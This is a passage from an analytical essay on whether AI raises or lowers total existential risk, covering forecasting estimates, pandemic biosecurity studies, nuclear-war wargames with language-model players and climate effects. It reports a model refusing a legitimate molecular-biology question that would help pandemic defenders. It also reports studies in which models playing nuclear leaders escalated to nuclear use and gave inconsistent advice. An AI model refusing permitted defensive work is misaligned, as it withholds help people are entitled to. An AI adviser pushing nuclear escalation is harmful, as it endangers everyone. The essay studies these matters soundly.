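The experts were not a typical sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* raised this, and one also noted that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange arguments.

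Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. An institute employee guessed that the question format probably affected the tournament's participants less.

In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The break-even rule compares AI risk with the other risks, so two people may agree about whether AI makes humanity safer even if one thinks every risk is ten times larger than the other does.

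### Other estimates of AI risk

Many other people have estimated AI risk without giving a matching figure for other risks. Hadshar's comparison includes estimates of AI risk from Carlsmith (5% by 2070), the forecasting site Metaculus (1.9% by 2100), and Fodor (0.0005% by 2120). McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts put the chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe at 18% on average, and a later survey in which the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

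In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Ord's background risk is about 0.8% over a decade if spread evenly, so on these two estimates, the risk from AI in that period is more than twelve times all the other risks combined.

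### The estimates and the break-even rule

To use the rule, we need the background risk without AI. The simplest method is to take the AI risk out of the total. On Ord's figures, humanity has a 5/6 chance of surviving all the risks and a 9/10 chance of surviving AI. Dividing the first by the second gives about a 92.6% chance of surviving everything else, so the background risk is about 7.4%.

The last column shows how much of the background risk AI would have to remove to offset its own.

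| Estimate | AI risk (*q*) | Background risk (*r*) | Share AI must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 14.7% | 30% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 7.4% | More than all of it |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.62% | 61% |
| Superforecasters, if human-level AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 0.62% | More than all of it |
| Experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 3.1% | 97% |
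| Experts, if human-level AI exists by 2070 | 6% | 3.1% | More than all of it |

The 2008 survey's figures are the only ones on which AI could leave much of the other risk in place and still lower the total. On Ord's figures, AI makes humanity less safe over the century even if it removes every other risk. If the other risks continued at the same rate for a second century and AI posed its 10% risk only once, AI would break even by removing about two thirds of the other risk.

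But Ord's figures are too rough to settle the matter. Suppose the risk from engineered pandemics were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 30, which is within the error he warned about. Combining his separate estimates would then give a background risk of about 15%, and AI would need to remove only about 63% of it.

The table has two rows about human-level AI because the rule depends on the risk from AI *if someone builds it*, whereas a forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 also reflects the chance that nobody builds advanced AI by then. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 1% under that assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. For AI experts, the figure rose from 2% to 6%.

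Hadshar presents these answers as AI risk, but the question was about human extinction and named no cause. Some participants may have included pandemics and wars, which would make the AI risk in those rows too high. Read literally, the question is about total extinction risk in a world with human-level AI. Judging whether AI lowers that risk also requires an estimate for a world without such AI, which the results do not include.

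The participants made all these forecasts by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rows that assume advanced AI arrives are more relevant to anyone who now thinks it is almost certain to arrive this century.

### Why group medians do not add up

Subtracting one median from another is also a problem because medians don't always add up. If three forecasters each put a different danger at 3% and the other two at zero, the median for each danger is zero, but the median for the total is 3%.

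The superforecasters' results may have the same problem. Their median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause, which was a separate question, is 1%. The gap could arise because separate medians need not add up to the median of the total, or because some dangers, such as technologies nobody has invented, had no question of their own.

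The result depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the superforecasters' background risk is everything in their total except AI, it is 0.62%, and AI can break even by removing 61% of it. If it includes only the dangers they estimated separately, it is 0.09%, and AI could not break even by removing all of it, because their AI risk of 0.38% is about four times as large. The experts' AI risk of 3% is also more than AI could offset by eliminating the risks from nuclear war and pathogens, which they put at roughly 1.6% together.

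The table therefore doesn't show what any one participant believed. A biologist who fears engineered viruses and thinks AI is fairly safe could believe, without contradiction, that AI would lower the total risk, even though the group's medians suggest otherwise.

### Counting AI's effects twice

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the background risk without AI. But forecasters usually estimate what they think will actually happen, and many expect advanced AI, so their figures for pandemics and war may already include its effects.

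Suppose a forecaster thinks other dangers would carry an 8% risk without AI but expects AI to cut that to 4%. The forecaster therefore answers 4% when asked about those dangers. If someone mistakes this for the risk without AI and halves it again, the rule allows an AI risk of only about 2%, when the correct limit is about 4.2%.

The mistake can also favour AI. Suppose the other dangers would carry a 4% risk without AI, but AI helps terrorists and raises it to 8%. If later AI systems cut the 8% in half, they only undo the harm AI did, so AI has no benefit to set against its own risk. Measuring from 8% would wrongly credit AI with removing four percentage points of risk.

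Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, suggests that something similar may have happened in the tournament, with some experts counting pathogens released deliberately by an AI as engineered pathogens. If so, their 1% estimate overstates the background risk, because in this debate those deaths belong with AI risk. Some experts may also have counted the same deaths again under AI.

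AI risk estimates have a similar problem. Ord's 10% estimate already accounts for a serious safety effort, so reducing it again for that effort would count the effort twice.

Future surveys could avoid much of this by asking each person to estimate total existential risk twice, once assuming nobody ever builds advanced AI and once assuming somebody does. The difference between the two answers gives their estimate of AI's net effect, and nobody has to decide which deaths to attribute to AI.

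### The case that all these numbers are too high

Some sceptics think the estimates on both sides of the comparison are far too high. Vasco Grilo, who believes Ord's estimates are many orders of magnitude too high, puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year. That is about 1 in 1.7 billion over a century, while Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. Grilo's yearly figures for asteroids and supervolcanoes are more than a hundred times lower than his figure for nuclear war.

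Grilo's figures don't cover all the background risk, since they include no separate estimate for engineered pandemics. If they did cover all of it, an AI risk of even one in a million would be more than a thousand times too high to justify.

He also argues that most extinctions would not be existential catastrophes. Grilo assumes that if something like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humanity, another intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve, on average, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. On these assumptions, the chance that none appears in time is about 0.05%. This lowers the risk only if another species would be an acceptable replacement for humanity. Under the definition used here, human extinction is an existential catastrophe whatever evolves afterwards.

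Accepting an estimate as low as Grilo's for nuclear war also requires great confidence in the model behind it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model omits something important and the true risk over a century is 1%. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million, more than a thousand times his figure. Scientists have studied nuclear weapons for about 80 years but have never observed a full nuclear war, so a chance of error that small seems optimistic.

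In a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues looked at how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome large obstacles. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

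Vermeer also wrote about the study in Scientific American. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he said pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom. The Los Angeles Times reported that he has since called predictions of extinction from AI "prophecies" rather than forecasts, because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

If the obstacles RAND describes would make it hard for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons or a virus, they would presumably make it hard for a government or terrorist group too. The study is therefore a reason to lower estimates of both AI risk and background risk, but it doesn't show which estimate should fall further.

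If the background risk and the risk from AI are both tiny, AI can lower the total only slightly, even if it removes more risk than it adds. For example, if the background risk is 0.01% and AI removes all of it while adding 0.005%, humanity's chance of survival rises by 1 in 20,000. Almost any ordinary benefit or harm from AI would then matter more to people alive today than that increase.

### What extinction estimates leave out

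Defenders of the argument reply to the sceptics that estimates of extinction alone leave out disasters whose survivors never rebuild. Including these disasters could raise the estimated risk substantially, because the superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. They thought such a catastrophe was about eight times as likely to leave survivors as to cause extinction.

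Suppose that humanity never recovers from one in ten of the catastrophes that leave survivors. On the superforecasters' estimates, background risk then roughly doubles, from 0.62% to about 1.3%, while AI risk rises from 0.38% to about 0.56%. AI would then need to remove about 43% of the background risk, instead of 61%, to offset the risk it adds. The effect is much smaller if survivors nearly always recover. There is little evidence on how often they would, because the modern world has never lost a tenth of its people in five years.

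A wider definition of existential risk also adds to the risk from AI. A permanent dictatorship that controls people through AI might kill few of them, so neither the extinction figures nor the catastrophe figures would include it. Counting such a dictatorship could cancel the advantage that the case for AI gains from counting failed recoveries.

The other reply is that sceptics' models cover only known dangers. Sceptics can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth or how much soot a nuclear war would produce, but they have no data on weapons that do not exist yet. The background risk could therefore be large even if the estimate for known dangers is low.

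### Most of the risk is where the evidence is thinnest

In Ord's estimates, more than 95% of the background risk comes from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, most of them unforeseen. Humanity's long record of surviving natural risks limits how large those risks can be. For nuclear war, Ord says there is no known scientific mechanism by which an all-out war with today's arsenals would cause extinction. New technologies have neither a long record nor a well-understood worst case that would justify a lower estimate.

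The estimates for pathogens vary enormously as a result. Williams compares 3.3% from Ord, about 2% from the 2008 survey, about 1% from the tournament's experts and about 0.01% from its superforecasters. Only seven biological experts answered the tournament's final survey. The organisers kept the question out of the team discussions for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so nobody had to explain their estimate.

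The experts' other answers make their 1% estimate harder to understand. They expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes by 2050 than the superforecasters did, and their median forecast was that no bioweapon would kill 100,000 people by then. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their forecasts of particular events. The experts could also have been thinking of attacks after 2050, or of a single very severe attack with no smaller one before it.

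The argument for AI depends heavily on these uncertain numbers. If Ord is right, AI could remove all the danger from nature, natural disease, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage and still offset an AI risk of only about 0.3%. Removing the danger from engineered pandemics would offset another 3.3%. To justify an AI risk much above 3.6%, AI would also have to protect humanity from technologies that nobody can yet describe.

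## Pandemics: whether AI helps defence more than attack

Engineered pandemics are the largest danger Ord names other than AI, at 1 in 30 for the century. AI can both lower and raise this danger, because much of the knowledge behind a vaccine also helps someone make a weapon. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design hundreds of new virus genomes, and 16 of them produced working viruses, as Coller recounts in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*. These viruses kill bacteria and cannot infect people, so similar ones might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Coller worries that someone could train a model to design viruses that do infect people.

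### Where AI can speed up the defence

If infections in an unchecked epidemic double every five days, 100 infections become about 100 million after 100 days. Some experts want a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a dangerous new pathogen, and the G7 countries have endorsed that goal. Coller objects that the goal suits natural outbreaks, but that an engineered virus might have spread around the world by then. At this doubling rate, every five days that AI saved would halve the number of people infected before the vaccine arrived.

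The first task is to notice the outbreak. AI can help by picking out suspicious genetic sequences in sewage samples. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If tools like this detected an outbreak two weeks earlier, there would be about a seventh as many infections when the response began. But they can only analyse samples that somebody has collected. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses Covid-19 to diagnose failures in existing monitoring systems, and counts money, infrastructure and governance as part of fixing them.

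Scientists then have to identify the pathogen and learn how it behaves. AI can already do some of the background research quickly. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking AI models about removing human cells from patient samples, which makes a pathogen's genetic material easier to find. An expert molecular biologist gave the two best answers 85%, one of which took less than four minutes to produce. Claude Opus 5.5, then Anthropic's newest leading model, refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The test had only one question and one grader, but it shows how safeguards against attackers can also hinder defenders.

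Vaccine design was fast even before today's AI. In 2020, scientists had a Covid vaccine candidate within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the United States had no doses until the end of the year. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved only a few days out of about eleven months. AI might save more time with a less familiar virus, or with drugs, which usually take longer to find. Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, said on its podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she hopes AI will find patterns in biology that people have missed and speed up the discovery of treatments.

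AI may also let more people use the specialised software biologists rely on for design. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI models on choosing and running such software. Many scored about 80% when choosing a tool for a stated function. They did worse on realistic design problems, and most could not run the software reliably. Any improvement would help both inexperienced vaccine researchers and inexperienced attackers.

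Trials are much harder to speed up. The main trials of the first Covid vaccines each enrolled at least 30,000 people, and researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. AI could help researchers choose candidates that are less likely to fail, but no current system predicts a vaccine's effects on the body well enough for regulators to waive human trials. Governments could accept weaker evidence in an emergency, but how much risk to impose on healthy people is a political decision.

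Vaccine manufacturing depends on factories that already exist. In 2020, the American government bought production capacity before anyone knew when a vaccine would be ready. Coller wants a permanent programme like this, even though it might sit unused for decades. AI could help run the factories and plan deliveries, but governments still decide which countries get the first doses, and some people refuse vaccines.

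So far, AI has helped most with reading and design, which were not the slowest steps in the pandemic response in 2020. An attacker can skip most of the slow steps, because a weapons project doesn't need a regulator's approval or billions of doses.

### What AI has given attackers

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using LLMs scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. SecureBio has since tested a pre-release model that outscored every other model it had tested. The novices' low score suggests that people fail to get much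 of an LLM's knowledge out of it, although the novices may also have had weaker models.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and LLMs with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

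Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. In an analysis planned after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a substantial one. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concluded in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was probably no large effect but that there were signs of modest help.

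One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people cannot learn from text. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing many times. The trial gives this some support, because both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the participants' conversations, found that the models were also frequently wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers were the main obstacle, better models could remove it even if users' hands-on skills did not improve. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial tested only mid-2025 models, so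 it cannot show whether wrong answers or a lack of hands-on skill matters more now.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. An AI reaches the first if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it can stand in for the rare expertise needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the first threshold when it released the model in September 2026. It did so as a precaution, because it finds it hard to be sure that any model has passed that threshold. It judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached the second. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature and made errors that non-experts did not notice.

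The second judgement may not hold for long. In June, Anthropic had said it was much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, noted that the assessment depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human work, which are hard for outsiders to repeat.

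There is little evidence of actual misuse. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. These requests suggest that some people are interested in misuse, but making a weapon takes far more than asking a chatbot for help. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

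### What forecasters expect

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts on biosecurity and biology and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' medians.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
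|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' estimate should therefore already have risen to 1.5%.

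The laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict its result. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%. When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI increased novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

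Experts therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The lower risk estimates deserve more weight for mid-2025 models, because the people who gave them had seen what novices could do with AI. Those estimates are a weaker guide to 2026 models.

The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's study remove about nine tenths of the extra risk. They require major economies to make DNA suppliers check customers and orders. They also require companies to stop users from getting around their models' restrictions and to keep their most capable models closed, so that nobody can download one and remove its protections. That last condition does not hold today. In bede.im's test, the best open models gave better answers than Anthropic's Opus 5. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but Coller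 warns that screening has to fail only once.

### Whether attack or defence wins in the end

An attacker can choose when to strike and try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of starting a large epidemic, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. If defenders halve each attempt's chance of success, the overall chance is still 39%. AI could increase the risk by enabling more people to attack and giving each of them more designs to try.

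Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who argues that vaccines would fail against an attacker who can generate a thousand variants that escape immunity. Software companies can fix a weakness in a program within days, but nobody can fix one in the human body that quickly. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) argues that AI advice and design tools could improve as quickly as computers do, while defences made of filters, factories and monitoring stations cannot.

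But defenders have far more money, people and laboratories than any terrorist group, and they can work in the open. They can also use physical barriers, such as air filters and masks. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, barriers have to block just over two thirds of transmissions. If air filters blocked half and masks blocked half of the rest, together they would block three quarters, which is enough. If each person would normally infect ten others, barriers would have to block more than 90%, which would require much better equipment and far more cooperation.

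A new variant that escapes every vaccine would still have to get through the filters and masks. This is the best reason to think that defence could win in the long run, but it depends little on AI. If governments would have installed the filters anyway, the protection does not count towards *f*, the share of background risk that AI removes. Protection counts towards *f* if AI makes the defences cheaper or better, or makes countries rich enough to buy equipment they would otherwise have gone without.

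### From an epidemic to extinction

The forecasts above concern epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, or about 1 in 80,000 of the world's population. Extinction would be much harder to cause. A disease that infected 90% of humanity and killed 90% of those infected would leave about 1.5 billion people alive. Even if both figures were 99.9%, about 16 million would survive, some because they lived in isolated places and others because they resisted the disease. But the survivors might fail to rebuild, and an attacker could release more than one disease, so an existential catastrophe could happen even if no single disease could kill everyone.

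An attacker needs to succeed only once to cause a large epidemic, but has to defeat almost every refuge to cause extinction. The defenders need only a few large groups to survive and recover. Protective equipment for the workers who supply food, water and power could therefore cut the risk of extinction sharply, even if it did not prevent a terrible epidemic.

People disagree widely about how often a large human-caused epidemic would lead to existential catastrophe. If the chance of such an epidemic stays at 0.3% a year, about one in nine would have to end in existential catastrophe to match Ord's figure for the century. The biological experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1%, which implies that about one such epidemic in 23 would cause extinction. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% implies about one in 2,300.

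A fivefold rise in large epidemics therefore need not mean a fivefold rise in existential risk. An AI that helps novices make known pathogens mainly adds epidemics that humanity would survive, while one that helps experts design new pathogens could cause fewer epidemics but add more existential risk. That makes Anthropic's second threshold more important here, but it is also harder to test.

### How long the dangerous years could last

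For the next few years, AI seems more likely to increase the danger from engineered pandemics than to reduce it, because attackers can act on its advice sooner than defenders can. The laboratory trial gives some reason to hope that the increase will be small.

Later protection could outweigh this if the dangerous years end soon enough. The table shows how long those years could last with AI still lowering total pandemic risk over a century. It assumes a risk of 0.3% a year without AI, and a lower risk with AI once the defences are in place.

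| Yearly risk during the dangerous years | AI later removes a quarter of the normal risk | Half | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (AI matches top virologists) | 6 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| 0.7% (AI makes novices five times as successful) | 16 years | 27 years | 40 years |
| 0.4% (widespread AI help, with safeguards) | 43 years | 60 years | 73 years |

These figures apply to existential risk only if that risk rises and falls in proportion to the risk of large epidemics. The dangerous years would have to be shorter if AI can soon design new pathogens, but could be longer if it mostly helps people make known ones.

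With good safeguards, AI would still lower pandemic risk over the century even if the dangerous period lasted decades. Without them, defenders might have only about ten years to build protections that governments need years to plan and pay for. AI would therefore probably raise this risk at first and lower it later, provided that governments build the physical defences and developers keep the most dangerous abilities away from attackers.

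Even then, the gain is modest on Ord's figures. If AI made pandemics five times as dangerous for five years and then halved the danger for the rest of the century, the existential risk from engineered pandemics would fall from 3.3% to about 2.4%. That would offset an AI risk of a little under 1%.

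## Nuclear war, climate change, natural hazards and unknown technologies

AI is most useful against dangers that persist because nobody knows how to stop them, and less useful when people know what to do but cannot agree to do it or make others comply. Governments have known for decades that they could end the danger of nuclear war by dismantling their weapons, but none wants to disarm first.

### Nuclear war: warning, verification and advice

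A nuclear war could start because a government wrongly believes it is under attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning a false alarm. AI could prevent some of these errors by comparing satellite, radar and other data faster than people can.

But people may trust a better system more. Suppose a warning system gives ten false alarms a decade, and officers are so used to them that the chance of anyone acting on each is 1 in 1,000. The chance of an accidental war is about 1% a decade. If AI cuts the false alarms to one a decade, but the chance of someone acting on it rises to 1 in 50, the risk doubles to 2%. Better warning makes war less likely only if the increase in trust doesn't outweigh the drop in false alarms.

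AI could also help verify arms treaties, for example by counting missile launchers in satellite images. This is useful mainly when two governments want a treaty but each fears that the other will cheat. Better ways of counting missiles would not have settled the dispute that led Russia, during its war in Ukraine, to suspend its participation in New START in 2023. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

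*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that language models could help leaders by summarising documents and predicting an adversary's next move. It also points out that leaders in a crisis often need to see the conflict from the other side, or to slow events down so that people can calm down. Faster analysis could give them more time to think, but only if they don't use it to act sooner.

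### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

If AI lets one side plan an attack in minutes instead of hours, the other side has less time to decide how to respond. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could speed up escalation, amplify human blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

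AI could also weaken deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide that ability because an attacker cannot find them all. AI might find more of them by picking out faint signals in data from sonar, satellites and drones. The software that counts launchers for a treaty could also help an attacker target them.

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and a rival has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the rival has about a 0.1% chance of finding all ten. If it has a 95% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is about 60%. A large fleet is therefore safe until tracking becomes very good, while a country with only one submarine on patrol is exposed much sooner. The attacker would also have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same time, and their owner could use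 AI to hide them better.

A government that fears losing its deterrent might put its missiles on higher alert, or let commanders launch them without waiting for orders. Either would make an accidental war more likely, even if the government was wrong to think a rival could find its submarines.

Superintelligence could create a similar fear on a larger scale. Bostrom expected it to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. If a government believes this and sees a rival about to build superintelligence, it has a motive to attack while its own weapons still work. Nuclear war is so destructive that the government would choose it only if it were almost certain of defeat otherwise. It might more readily sabotage the rival's data centres, but that could also lead to war. A promise to share control of the technology would reduce the motive to attack, but only if the two governments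 could agree on it and trust each other to keep it.

### Wargames with AI players

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models behaved as leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

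In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in a limited area. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
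| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice because simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Gemini chose all-out war once. After one side took a nuclear action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. The result is still worrying, because a long-range missile takes only about half an hour to arrive and real nuclear crises can therefore have very short deadlines.

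In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models separate multiple-choice questions instead of having them play whole games. They varied 151 scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

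The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

### How far the games apply to real crises

The gap between 2% of answers and 95% of games arises partly because each game includes many choices. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap may come from the models, the scenarios or the way the two sides provoked each other.

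In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game with AI players, set between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. Some of it may come from the instructions. Payne told a model in at least one scenario that its opportunity might not come again, and he gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leader. All his games also ended with a winner, whereas a real nuclear war might not have one.

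Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same test, so their results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Jensen and colleagues do cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

Real governments are also unlikely to let a language model launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of that decision. The more realistic concern is that leaders will take a model's advice because they have no time to question it. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton, as saying that extremely short timelines could give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI.

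The games are therefore better evidence about AI as an adviser than about AI in command. An adviser that readily suggests nuclear threats could make them seem normal, and one that changes its recommendation when asked again is unreliable in a crisis. But the games do not show how often leaders would follow bad advice or how often good advice would prevent a war.

In the near term, AI seems more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war than to lower it. One country can use AI to speed up its planning or track submarines by itself, while treaties and safer alert levels usually require its rivals to cooperate. A trustworthy superintelligence might help governments reach agreements, but only if they trusted it.

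Even if AI eliminated the danger of nuclear war, it would directly remove little existential risk, because Ord puts that danger at only 1 in 1,000 for the century. AI could reduce risk much more by preventing wars that would worsen other dangers.

### Climate change

Climate change could kill millions of people and leave many more poorer without coming close to ending humanity. Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change and other environmental damage together at about 0.2%. Halving it would offset an AI risk of only about 0.1%. Climate change could also make wars more likely and governments weaker, but most of AI's effects on climate change count as ordinary benefits and harms rather than changes in existential risk.

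Countries already know many ways to cut emissions, and the main obstacles are money, infrastructure and politics. But if AI helped engineers make clean energy cheaper than coal everywhere, countries would have a reason to switch even without a treaty.

AI also uses a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. These totals include work other than AI, but consumption at AI-focused data centres grew fastest, by 50% in 2025. The energy used for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses, such as making videos and running agents, can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

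The IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the electricity sector. Its *AI and climate change* estimates that wide adoption of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes that year. The tools can, for example, find methane leaks or reduce the energy that factories, vehicles and buildings use. The cut would be about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios's *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

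On these figures, AI would need to deliver only a quarter of the possible cuts to offset the emissions of all data centres. But the IEA found no momentum towards wide adoption, and said the effect could be marginal even in 2035. The energy companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Savings can also encourage more consumption, as when people switch from public transport to self-driving cars.

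Economic growth could cancel more of the gain. In its 2026 report, the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035, but that faster growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. Whether emissions rise or fall would then depend mostly on how clean the energy is. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

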